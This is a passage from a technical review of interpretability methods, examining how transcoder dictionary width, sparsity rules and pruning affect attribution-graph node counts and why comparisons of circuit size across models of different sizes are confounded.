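Ameisen and colleagues attribute such repetition partly to the growth of the residual stream. In many models, its norm increases exponentially from layer to layer, and the model rescales it before each sublayer. A signal that an early layer writes once therefore becomes relatively weaker, and later layers have to amplify it to keep it readable.

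Suppose the residual stream grows by 5% per layer. A signal that nothing amplifies would shrink to about 42% of its original share after 18 layers and about 17% after 36. To keep the share constant, each layer must add about 5% to the signal. A per-layer dictionary may need a separate feature in every layer to represent this, up to 18 in the shallower model and 36 in the deeper one. A cross-layer dictionary can use one feature that writes to all the layers.

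Depth alone could therefore double this part of a per-layer count, even if both models only maintain the Copenhagen signal. Real chains are often shorter, since not every layer has to amplify every signal, and growth may be slower in deeper models. But larger models in a family usually have more layers, which tends to make per-layer graphs grow with model size. The additional nodes may represent real computation, but it maintains a signal rather than adding steps of reasoning.

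Such chains help explain why the cross-layer dictionary did better in the examples compared earlier, where its average path had 2.3 steps against 3.7 and its replacement score was 0.61 against 0.37. Each figure comes from a single prompt.

In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested whether this advantage holds in GPT-2. They gave the cross-layer and per-layer dictionaries roughly the same number of parameters. Because cross-layer features need more decoder vectors, the cross-layer dictionary had only 32,768 features per layer, compared with 131,072 in the per-layer ones. It still generally had better replacement scores at the same L0. The researchers describe the per-layer results as worse but not dramatically so, which implies a smaller gap than the single example of 0.61 against 0.37 suggests.

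The same paper also tests skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from an MLP's input to its output. In GPT-2, these reduced reconstruction error without improving the replacement score, probably because the connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the connection carries counts toward reconstruction, but only the part that comes from features counts toward the replacement score. Skip transcoders did have some overall advantage in Llama 3.2 1B, so this result depends on the model.

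### When a shorter graph is wrong

A cross-layer dictionary removes repetition, but it can also remove real steps. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism.

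The sparsity penalty encourages this kind of shortcut. It charges for a feature according to the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. A feature that writes with a strength of 1 to each of *N* layers has a joint length of

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}.$$

A single feature that writes to 16 layers with a length of 1 in each has a combined length of √16, or 4, while 16 separate features with a length of 1 have a total length of 16. The penalty levels off, which changes the exact amounts, but the single feature is still penalised less. In a TopK dictionary, writing to more layers adds no penalty, because the limit applies only to the number of active features. Training therefore favours early features that write directly to many later layers, whether or not the model computes those results in one step.

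*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the problem in a small network with a known mechanism. The network checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Its first layer makes the comparisons and its second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers' outputs perfectly using only first-layer features that responded to particular combinations of inputs. A graph built from this transcoder would show a one-step lookup, although the network computes the answer in two steps. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer dictionaries sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

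Per-layer graphs aren't a reliable standard either. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, gives the example of a one-layer network that computes absolute values with two neurons for each number. Even with no layers to skip, a transcoder can learn a different mechanism from the one the network uses. So when per-layer and cross-layer dictionaries give different node counts, neither count is automatically correct. The per-layer count may include repeated features, and the cross-layer count may omit steps.

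### Sparsity from training and from pruning

Researchers can get a small circuit by training a sparse dictionary or by pruning the graph from a less sparse one. Lindsey and colleagues compared combinations of the two in GPT-2. For a given final size, graphs scored worse when they relied on training alone or on very heavy pruning. The best results came from training with an L0 about 5 to 10 times the intended number of features per token after pruning, which means an L0 of 100 to 200 for a final circuit with 20 features per token.

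Two circuits of the same size can explain different amounts, depending on how much sparsity, dictionary type and pruning each reduced the node count. Training a dictionary with a final circuit size in mind is useful for explaining one model, but it makes that size a poor measurement of the model.

### Four ways to choose which features fire

The Cross-Layer TopK study of November 2026 gives the clearest view of how the choice of sparsity rule affects a graph. Zhuo and colleagues trained four dictionaries on Qwen3-8B, each with 32,768 features per layer, using the same 3.2 billion tokens. All four are cross-layer transcoders. They differ in how they choose the active features:

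- *Per-Layer TopK* activates the 10 strongest features in each of the 36 layers, for a total of 360 per token.
- *Cross-Layer TopK* activates the 360 strongest features for each token, wherever they are. It measures strength as activation multiplied by the joint length of the decoder vectors.
- *Cross-Layer BatchTopK* shares one budget across all layers and all tokens in a training batch, with an average of 360 per token. After training, a fixed threshold for each feature replaces the shared budget.
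- *JumpReLU* uses learned thresholds and a penalty that pushes L0 towards a target of 360.

Some layers were much harder to reconstruct than others. With Per-Layer TopK, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. An average FVU of 28% therefore understates how much variance the dictionary misses in the middle of the model.

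Cross-Layer TopK moved features towards the difficult layers. It used 12 to 14 per token in most of layers 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, and only 0.9 in layer 36. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features a layer received had a correlation of 0.85 with its error under Per-Layer TopK. Layer 3 received 13.8 features despite its low error, probably because early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. The same incentive can produce misleading shortcuts.

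This reallocation lowered the error in 27 layers and raised it in the last nine, with changes of at most about two percentage points in any layer. The effect on where nodes appear was much larger. On a 20-token prompt, Per-Layer TopK gives 200 feature nodes in every layer. Cross-Layer TopK gives about 287 in layer 16 and 18 in layer 36, though the total is 7,200 in both cases. JumpReLU also peaks in layer 16, with about 570. Someone counting nodes by depth could easily mistake such a pattern for a fact about where the model does its computation.

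Zhuo and colleagues then built attribution graphs for 100 prompts, the same ones for every dictionary:

| Design | L0 | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

All four designs aimed for 360 active features (L0), but JumpReLU ended up with more and BatchTopK with fewer. JumpReLU's penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target, so near the target it becomes too weak to lower L0 further. BatchTopK's thresholds were too high, especially for rare features, because the procedure estimates them from the batches in which a feature was most active. As a result, JumpReLU gives 56% more feature nodes before pruning than BatchTopK for the same model, width and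 intended sparsity.

JumpReLU also had the worst error but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its extra active features, which give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a JumpReLU dictionary with an L0 of 360. BatchTopK matched Per-Layer TopK's replacement score with fewer active features and a higher error, so being free to distribute features across layers may matter too.

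Replacement scores compare dictionaries fairly only at equal L0. The fairest comparison here is between Per-Layer TopK and Cross-Layer TopK, because both activate 360 features and differ only in how they allocate them. The increase in score from 0.577 to 0.617 is therefore good evidence for the cross-layer rule, at least on this model. Comparisons between models often don't control for L0. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used low-L0 transcoders for its smallest and largest models and standard ones for the two in between.

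Raising the score or lowering the error can require many more nodes. When Zhuo and colleagues varied the budget $k$ of Cross-Layer TopK from 5 to 20 features per layer, FVU scaled as $k^{-0.13}$. Given an FVU of 27.1% at 10 features per layer, this implies about 29.6% at 5 and 24.7% at 20. On a 20-token prompt, the same change raises the number of feature nodes before pruning from 3,600 to 14,400, so four times as many nodes reduce the error by only about five percentage points. Doubling the width cuts FVU by about 11% of its value, slightly more than doubling the number of active features does, and adds no feature nodes before pruning.

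## What existing comparisons across model sizes show

Several studies have traced feature circuits in models of different sizes, but none held dictionary width, L0 and replacement error equal across the models. Their node counts therefore can't show how much more a larger model computes. Some of these studies contain good evidence about how larger models differ, mostly from experiments that compare a model with itself, or that change a model's features and measure the effect on its output.

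### Planning features in five Qwen3 models

Hanna and Ameisen studied whether larger models plan ahead more, using prompts in which the next word depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that will output "accountant" should first output "an". The test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 required "an". A second set had 360 subtraction problems about animals, where the verb should be "is" if one animal remains and "are" otherwise.

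All five models usually produced "a" where it was correct. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never produced "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model did in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. On the subtraction problems, the 8B and 14B models always produced "is" where it was correct, while the smaller models mostly failed. These failures weren't due to arithmetic, since the smaller models output the right number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". These results don't involve dictionaries, so the problems discussed so far don't affect them.

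The circuits do depend on dictionaries. These all have the same width, so the expansion ratio falls as the models grow. The last column below assumes that every layer in a model has the same L0 as the one layer Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in it.

| Model | Length of activation vector | Expansion ratio | Layers | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1,024 | 160 | 28 | Not measured |
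| Qwen3 1.7B | 2,048 | 80 | 28 | About 530 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 64 | 36 | About 1,260 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 40 | 36 | About 1,580 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 32 | 40 | About 2,240 |

Hanna and Ameisen defined a planning feature as one that fires on the last token of the prompt and meets at least one of two criteria: it makes the planned word more likely, or the word appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. On prompts that called for "an", the two smallest models rarely had any active planning features. The 4B and 8B models had many when they answered correctly and far fewer when they didn't. The 14B model had many in both cases. The researchers plotted these counts without giving exact figures.

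Differences in the number of planning features may not reflect how planning grows with model size, because the dictionaries also change across the series in ways that could raise or lower the count. The largest model, at 14B, has the narrowest dictionary relative to its activation vector, which may mean less feature splitting and therefore a lower count. It also has about four times as many active features per token as the 1.7B model. If the same share of active features met the definition of a planning feature in both models, the 14B model would have about four times as many planning features without doing any more planning.

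A fourfold difference wouldn't easily explain why the small models usually have no planning features. Their failure to say "an" also suggests that they really lack something. But the researchers searched only for features linked to the intended word, and small models were more likely to continue with a different one, even when given the correct article. The search may therefore have missed some of their planning features.

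### Comparing a model with itself

Comparing the 4B model's successes with its failures is more reliable than comparing the 4B and 14B models. In the first comparison, the dictionary's width, training and sparsity stay the same, so they cannot explain why fewer planning features were active when the model failed.

The dictionary can still bias such a contrast if it covers some prompts better than others. Dictionaries tend to learn common concepts first, and a model may also do better on common words. The 8B model might succeed on "engineer" and fail on a rarer profession, while its dictionary has a feature only for "engineer". The count would then differ even if the model represented both words equally well. Comparing successes and failures on words of similar frequency would test for this bias.

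Hanna and Ameisen also measured how much of the prompt's influence on the output passed through planning features. On "an" prompts, this share was larger when the model answered correctly. On "a" prompts, the pattern was reversed and weaker. The two kinds of prompt had roughly equal numbers of planning features, so even within one model, similar feature counts can accompany different roles.

A share of influence is also less sensitive to feature splitting than a feature count. If one "accountant" feature splits into two that together have the same effect, the count doubles but their combined share stays about the same. Replacement error can still lower the share, because influence that passes through error nodes isn't attributed to any feature.

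### Why interventions are better evidence

To test whether the planning features mattered, the researchers set them to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five on prompts where it had failed. For "an" prompts, zeroing the features made the correct article less likely and multiplying them made it much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. For "a" prompts, both changes had almost no effect. Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen active features didn't help, though removing random features sometimes did harm.

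Such an experiment changes the original model's activations and measures its output. The dictionary only has to supply a direction that affects the output, not explain the rest of the computation or divide it into the right number of parts. A positive result is therefore fairly robust to differences in width and replacement error. The size of an effect is harder to compare across models. Boosting improved the larger models slightly more, but multiplying all planning features by five is also a larger intervention in a model that has more of them.

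Negative results are weaker evidence, because researchers can't change a feature that the dictionary doesn't have. In a Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. They suspect that the Qwen3 models are not very good at Spanish, but features missing from the dictionaries could produce the same result.

They raise this doubt about the subtraction problems. Features for the number 1 were more common than features for 2 and 3, and higher numbers had even fewer. The same counts could arise either because the models have special representations for low numbers, which occur often in text, or because the transcoders missed the models' representations of higher numbers.

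A test on Chinese shows how an intervention can reveal a step that is missing from the graph. Chinese nouns take measure words, similar to "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". For ten sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features from one sentence with those from another and checked whether the measure word changed to match. Success generally rose with model size, from about 20% to 52%. When they repeated the test with all the later features held fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, the effects were about half as large.

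Something between the planning features and the output must therefore carry the rest of the effect. Many graphs had features for measure words in general but none for the specific measure word. Hanna and Ameisen point out that an intermediate step can exist in the model's later MLPs even when the transcoders miss it; a node count would leave out such a step.

Interventions can also support comparisons between very different models when the question is whether a particular step exists. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2 2B both seem to use "Texas" as an intermediate step when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Gemma, Hanna and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and boosted "California" features from another prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer. This is good evidence for the intermediate step in Gemma,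 regardless of how many features its dictionary uses to represent Texas.

### Do larger models spread a task over more features?

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* makes a more direct claim about the number of features. It examines AI agents that save facts from a conversation, decide whether to update their stored memories, and later use them to answer questions. The paper compares four Qwen3 models using transcoders of the same width and concludes that larger models spread fact extraction over more features.

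For each model, the researchers traced 200 prompts and ranked features by how often they recurred. They set the top features to zero and measured the change in the probability of the model's own top prediction. The table gives the difference between this change and the change from zeroing random active features in the same layers. The last column gives the effect of zeroing the top 10 features as a share of the largest effect in the row.

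| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Share reached by top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 63% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 82% |

The results fit the claim from 4B to 8B but not from 8B to 14B, because the 14B model reaches a larger share of its maximum with its first ten features than the 8B model. The dictionaries may partly explain this, since the study used a low-L0 transcoder for the 14B model and a standard one for the 8B model. When fewer features fire, each may account for more of the effect.

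This method is better than counting nodes in a graph because it measures what features do in the real model. But feature splitting would still raise the number of features needed to produce a given effect.

Another of the paper's experiments casts doubt on what a circuit's size means. The researchers switched off the features that covered 80% of the attribution for extracting facts and using them, while the whole memory system ran. The share of facts recalled fell from 90% to 24% in the 8B model but rose slightly in the 14B model, from 92% to 97%. A circuit can therefore cover most of the attribution in a large model without being necessary for the task. The rest of the model may compensate for its loss, or the important activity may lie outside the features the dictionary found.

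The results from the smallest model (0.6B) are a similar reason for caution. It recalled 54% of the facts, so some part of it must extract them, yet switching off its top ten features for extracting facts had no detectable effect. Switching off its features for deciding whether to update a memory did have a clear effect.

That difference between the two kinds of task also appeared in Gemma 3, with dictionaries from a different team. In the 1B model, only the features for managing memories had a clear effect, while at 4B the features for extracting and using facts did too. Because both sets of dictionaries gave the same order, the pattern is less likely to come from a quirk of either one. It did not hold in a second memory system, where the model writes structured notes instead of free sentences and features for writing memories already had an effect at 0.6B.

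### Graphs of larger models leave more unexplained

For each model, Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for up to 200 short passages of ordinary text that the model continued correctly. In Gemma 3, the median replacement score fell steadily as model size increased.

| Model | Layers | Median replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 0.50 |
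| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 0.49 |

Two of the Qwen3 models in the planning study follow the same pattern. The 8B model scored 0.49 and the 14B model scored 0.40, even though the 14B model's dictionary had more active features per layer.

The Gemma dictionaries have similar L0 values per layer, so the decline isn't simply a result of sparser dictionaries. Longer paths could also lower the score. If the completeness score were 0.85 in every model, the approximation introduced earlier would give an average path of about 2.9 steps for a replacement score of 0.62 and about 4.4 steps for a score of 0.49. Paths about 50% longer could therefore produce the whole decline, and the 27B model has more than twice as many layers as the 1B model.

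Error nodes carry about 38% of the influence in the typical 1B graph and 51% in the typical 27B graph. If researchers pruned both graphs with the usual 80% rule and compared their sizes, they would be comparing explanations that cover different amounts of the computation.

### A trend that a fixed width can produce

Shabalin and Piotrowski also report a trend across model sizes that comes largely from holding dictionary width constant. In the later layers of Gemma 3, the share of dictionary features that closely match single neurons rises from 3.6% in the 1B model to 17.7% in the 27B model. The researchers attribute the rise to the number of neurons, which grows with the model while dictionary width stays the same, rather than to larger models relying more on single neurons to represent concepts.

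Their own figures can be used to check this. They treat the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate units, so a layer with 10,240 neurons has 20,480 units that a feature could match. The middle column below shows the number of units divided by the dictionary width.

| Model | Neuron units as a share of width | Features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3% | 3.6% |
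| Gemma 3 4B | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 21.3% | 9.4% |

In Gemma, the share of matching features grows almost fivefold, while the number of neurons grows about threefold. Neuron growth therefore accounts for most of the trend, but leaves a factor of about 1.6 unexplained. In Qwen3, the number of neurons grows 2.8 times and the share of matching features 2.5 times, so neuron growth accounts for the whole increase.

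In the width experiment on one layer of Gemma 3 4B described earlier, the number of features that matched neurons stayed between about 8,000 and 14,000, so their share of the dictionary fell from 25% at the smallest width to about 1% at the largest. Changing the width for one model thus changed this share much more than moving from the smallest Gemma model to the largest.

These figures measure the number of matching features, not a circuit's node count, so they don't give a correction for circuit sizes. But they show how a fixed dictionary width can create a trend across models, because a statistic may depend on the ratio between something that grows with the model and something the researcher holds constant.

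The composition of the circuits may change as well. In graphs pruned to 25 features per token, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features matching neurons made up 45% of the nodes in the last third of the layers in Gemma 3 1B and 72% in Gemma 3 27B. Even when the number of nodes is fixed, width still affects which features the dictionary contains. In the experiment on the 4B model, widening the dictionary also reduced the share of feature activations that came from neuron-matching features, from 25% to 13%. The increase in these features' share of the circuits between 1B and 27B could therefore come from the models, the dictionaries or both.

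### Circuits in models up to 70 billion parameters

Marks and colleagues built feature circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B, but these circuits are hard to compare across sizes because the models come from different families. Their activation vectors also differ in length, with 512 entries in Pythia and 2,304 in Gemma, so dictionaries of equal width would have an expansion ratio 4.5 times as high for Pythia. Gemma has 26 layers to Pythia's six, which leaves more room for repeated features.

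Marks and colleagues also prune with a fixed threshold, which can be strict for one model and lenient for another, depending on how strongly each model prefers the right answer and how many features contribute to that preference. Their circuits show that the method works on two models, but a difference in circuit size wouldn't show which model's computation is more complicated.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports circuits for the widest range of model sizes, from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-70B. Its dictionaries all have an expansion ratio of 8. Each one reconstructs the activations of its own layer, with an added training term for predicting the next layer's features. The dictionaries are therefore closer to sparse autoencoders than to the transcoders used for Qwen3, although the paper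 calls them cross-layer transcoders.

The table gives their results for adding two numbers modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The last column is the accuracy of the circuit alone as a share of the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Layers | Width per layer | Nodes | Nodes per layer | Accuracy preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 6,144 | 49 | 4.1 | 97% |
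| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 8,192 | 71 | 3.0 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16,384 | 124 | 5.2 | 91% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 20,480 | 156 | 4.9 | 89% |
| Llama-7B | 32 | 32,768 | 198 | 6.2 | 87% |
| Llama-70B | 80 | 65,536 | 347 | 4.3 | 82% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters grows about 600-fold and the number of circuit nodes grows sevenfold. Uddin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the algorithm stays relatively compact. But the number of layers also grows almost sevenfold, so the smallest and largest circuits have nearly the same number of nodes per layer. The increase in nodes could come largely from features that repeat across more layers.

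Depth can't explain all of their results. On WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a pronoun refers to, the circuit grows from 312 nodes in GPT-2 Large to 487 in Llama-7B, although Llama-7B has four fewer layers. Llama-7B's dictionary is also more than three times as wide, so model size and dictionary width again change together.

The circuits also preserve different amounts of performance. The paper treats a circuit as sufficient if it preserves more than 90% of the full model's accuracy, and the circuits for the three largest models in the table fall short of that. Reaching it would presumably take more nodes, perhaps many more, since the last few points of coverage can take many nodes, as they did in the acronym graph described earlier. A comparison at equal performance could therefore show a much steeper rise in node count.

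The preserved accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the full models' accuracy. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time on this task. If GPT-2 Small got only 3% of the sums right, a circuit that got 2.9% right would also preserve 97% of its accuracy.

Dictionary training and circuit search may have favoured the small models. Each dictionary was trained on the same 100 million tokens, although the largest has more than ten times as many features per layer as the smallest. By the rule that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, the largest would need nearly five times as much training data as the smallest. A neural network helped to select the nodes for each circuit. The paper describes training this network on labels from people or from exhaustive searches of small models, so it may have selected nodes less well in large ones.

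One of the baseline results is also implausible. Uddin and colleagues report that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 Small found a 47-node circuit in four hours. Even with only 47 candidate nodes, an exhaustive search would have had to test about 140 trillion combinations, or nearly ten billion per second, so the search must have worked in some other way. Because of this and the missing accuracies, the paper is weak evidence for any particular relationship between model size and circuit size.

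### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied dictionary width within each of several models and reported the resulting node counts. Without those counts, we can't tell whether the effect of width is small compared with the difference between two models, or whether wider dictionaries would change which model has the larger circuit.

The closest experiments either vary the dictionary width in a single model, as Li and Subramani did, or compare several models at a single width, as Hanna and Ameisen did. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries come in the same set of widths for every model size, so researchers could make a first attempt at varying both without training new dictionaries.

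## Matching dictionaries before comparing node counts

Two models of different sizes can't share an ordinary dictionary, because their activation vectors have different lengths. Researchers train a separate dictionary for each model and have to choose whether to match them on width, expansion ratio, L0, error, replacement score or training compute. The quantities they don't match can still change the node count.

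The last column of this table assumes that the larger model is harder to reconstruct, as it was in the GPT-4 family.

| Held equal | What can still differ | Likely effect on the larger model's count |
|---|---|---|
| Width per layer | Expansion ratio, L0, error | Union count too low, because its features split less |
| Expansion ratio | Number of features, L0, error | Too high or too low, depending on how many more concepts it has |
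| L0 | Width, error | None before pruning if the totals match; either direction afterwards |
| FVU | Width, L0 | Too high, because it needs a wider or less sparse dictionary |
| Replacement score | Width, L0, error at each step | Too high, especially if the model is deeper |
| Training compute | Width, training tokens, error | Union count too low, because its dictionary is narrower or less well trained |

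### Matching the size of the dictionary

The simplest rule is to give every layer's dictionary the same width in both models, as in the Qwen3 dictionaries that Hanna and Ameisen used. A 28-layer model then has 4.6 million features in total, and a 40-layer model has 6.6 million. If the larger model represents many more concepts, it has fewer features for each one, and its general features are less likely to split.

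*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language differs between periods and between languages, instead sets the dictionary's size in proportion to the number of dimensions in the model's activation vector, so that features per dimension stay comparable. This would equalise splitting only if the number of concepts also grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, which nobody has established. If the number of concepts grows more slowly, the larger model's dictionary has spare features that can split, and if it grows faster, the dictionary has too few features.

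Equal expansion ratios can also require a lot of compute. Giving Qwen3 14B the 0.6B model's ratio of 160 would take 819,200 features per layer, which comes to about 336 billion dictionary parameters over 40 layers. Lowering the small model's ratio to 32 would take much less compute, since it needs only 32,768 features per layer, but it would probably leave more of that model unexplained.

A dictionary may use fewer features than its stated width. When Zhuo and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32,768 features per layer for Qwen3-8B, 41% of the features in the JumpReLU version were dead by the end of training, compared with 3% in the Per-Layer TopK version. That left about 19,000 live features per layer in the JumpReLU version and 32,000 in the TopK version. A comparison at equal width should therefore also match the number of live features.

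Training dictionaries with equal compute puts the larger model at a disadvantage because each of its features takes more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours to train on an H100, a data-centre GPU. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B takes 3,844 hours, about 18 times as long. If the number of training tokens shrank along with the number of features, 210 hours would be enough to train only about 1.2 million features for the larger model. Gao and colleagues also question the usual practice of training a dictionary to the lowest error a compute budget allows, since researchers want its features rather than its reconstructions.

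### Matching sparsity

Researchers who match L0 have to choose between matching the average per layer and matching the total. With 50 active features per layer, a 28-layer model has 1,400 per token and a 40-layer model has 2,000. Matching the totals at 1,400 leaves the deeper model with 35 per layer. It also guarantees that both models have the same number of feature nodes before pruning, whatever they compute. The node counts can then differ only after pruning, when the deeper model's extra error can raise or lower its count.

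Matching is easiest with TopK dictionaries, which set L0 directly. Zhuo and colleagues point out that when a sparsity penalty lets L0 shift with width, the effects of width and L0 can't be separated.

### Matching error

Equal FVU doesn't determine the node count either, because there are different ways to reach the same error. Suppose the larger model's dictionary misses 30% of the variance and the smaller model's misses 27%. At the rates Zhuo and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B, closing this gap would take 1.9 times as many features in the larger model's dictionary or 2.2 times as many active features per token (L0). Raising L0 this much more than doubles the number of feature nodes before pruning, while widening the dictionary leaves it unchanged.

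Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare reconstruction error between dictionaries of different widths. A wider dictionary has more features to choose from, so it can reach a low error more easily without describing the model better.

The replacement score relates more directly to circuits, but a deeper model has more trouble reaching a given score. By the approximation used earlier, a graph with an average path of 3 steps reaches a replacement score of 0.6 if each step is 84% complete. With an average path of 4.5 steps, each step has to be 89% complete, so the error per step must be about a third lower. The deeper model would therefore need a better dictionary to get the same score, and a better dictionary usually has more features or lets more of them fire.

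### Why one dictionary per model is not enough

Let $N_S(n,k)$ be the node count for a small model whose dictionary has width *n* and an L0 of *k*, and let $N_L(n,k)$ be the same for a large model. When both dictionaries have the same *n* and *k*, the large model tends to keep more error. To remove that difference, a researcher can widen its dictionary to $n'$, but this invites more feature splitting. The resulting difference in node counts has two parts:

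$$N_L(n',k) - N_S(n,k) = \underbrace{N_L(n',k) - N_L(n,k)}_{\text{effect of widening}} + \underbrace{N_L(n,k) - N_S(n,k)}_{\text{gap at unequal error}}$$

A study with one dictionary per model measures only the total difference in node counts. It can't show how much of that difference comes from widening the dictionary, and even the gap at equal width combines the effect of the model with the effect of the extra replacement error. Measuring the effect of widening requires at least two dictionaries of different widths for the same model.

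### Comparing curves instead of single counts

A better design is to train dictionaries at several widths and L0 values in each model, then prune each graph at several thresholds. For each dictionary, the researcher can plot the number of nodes against the completeness score after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues draw such curves for single dictionaries to show how much completeness falls at each level of pruning. With curves for both models, the researcher can compare their node counts at the same completeness score.

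The following numbers are invented. They show how many feature nodes a small and a large model need to reach each completeness score, with dictionaries of 32,000 or 128,000 features per layer.

| Completeness score | Small model, 32k | Small model, 128k | Large model, 32k | Large model, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 30 | 33 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 38 | 42 | 62 | 66 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 66 | Not reached | 110 |

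Suppose a researcher compares the two 32k dictionaries using the usual 80% pruning rule. The small model's circuit has 60 feature nodes and a completeness score of 0.80, while the large model's has 45 nodes and a score of 0.65. By node count alone, the large model's circuit looks a quarter smaller. But at an equal score of 0.65, the small model needs only 30 nodes to the large model's 45, so the small model's circuit is smaller. At 0.80, the large model needs the wider dictionary and 110 nodes, compared with 60 or 66 for the small one.

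In this example, widening the dictionary changes each count by about a tenth. The gap between the models is much bigger, so they rank the same way whichever widths one compares. If widening had raised the small model's count at 0.65 from 30 to 60, the ranking would depend on the width, and the data wouldn't show which model uses more features.

Pruning can't add coverage that a dictionary lacks, so the curves can be compared only up to the highest score both models reach. If that score is low, the comparison covers just the few strongest features in each model. A model with a few strong features and many weak ones could look simple at that score and complicated at a higher one.

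Keeping only the dictionary that needs the fewest nodes would also be a mistake. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with a separate feature for every possible activation. Only one feature fires for each activation and the reconstruction is perfect, but the features reveal no structure. A circuit built from such a dictionary would be tiny for a model of any size, so the curves for different widths should stay separate.

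### Wider dictionaries can be less faithful

Even at equal completeness, one dictionary may match its model's mechanism better than the other. In the test described earlier, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the 18-layer model and its local replacement model. They changed active features, and also pushed the activations in the direction that a feature reads or in a random direction. Larger dictionaries did worse in this test despite their lower error.

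The direction of the effects was about equally accurate across dictionary sizes, though the largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful when the disturbance came from changing a feature. Errors in the size of the effects were much more serious and were also worse for larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that these errors come partly from freezing the denominators that rescale the residual stream.

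Widening a large model's dictionary to match a small model's error may therefore make the dictionary less faithful. This risk is a reason to run the same disturbance test on every dictionary in a comparison. It doesn't justify preferring narrow dictionaries, because the effect on direction was mild and the evidence comes from one small model.

### What a study should report

For readers to judge a difference between two models, a study should give:

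- the width, the number of features that ever fire, and the L0 and FVU of each layer;
- feature nodes and error nodes separately, at several pruning thresholds, with the completeness and replacement scores after pruning;
- any cap on the number of nodes traced, and how often graphs reached it;
- per-prompt, union and consensus counts on the same prompts;
- results from at least two training runs of each dictionary, with different random starting weights;
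- how closely each dictionary's responses to disturbances match the model's.

Two training runs with the same settings can produce dictionaries with quite different features, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B. Circuits built from those dictionaries might still have similar node counts, but that needs checking. If two runs on the same model differ by 20 nodes, a 20-node gap between models is not evidence that the models differ.

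A fair comparison also needs identical prompts that both models complete correctly with the same token. When Hanna and Ameisen studied rhyming couplets, they kept up to 100 examples per model in which that model completed the rhyme. Each model had also written its own second line, so the graphs traced different words in different contexts. This was reasonable for studying how each model rhymes, but not for comparing circuit sizes, because the larger models may have succeeded on harder couplets.

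Using only prompts that both models answer correctly restricts the comparison to what the smaller model can do. If the smaller model gets 30% of the prompts right and the larger one 60%, at most 30% remain, and these are probably the easier ones. Researchers should report how many prompts remain. Confidence filters cause a similar problem. Zhuo and colleagues dropped prompts on which Qwen3-8B gave the correct token a probability above about 82%, to avoid trivial predictions. Applying such a filter separately to two models would remove different prompts for each.

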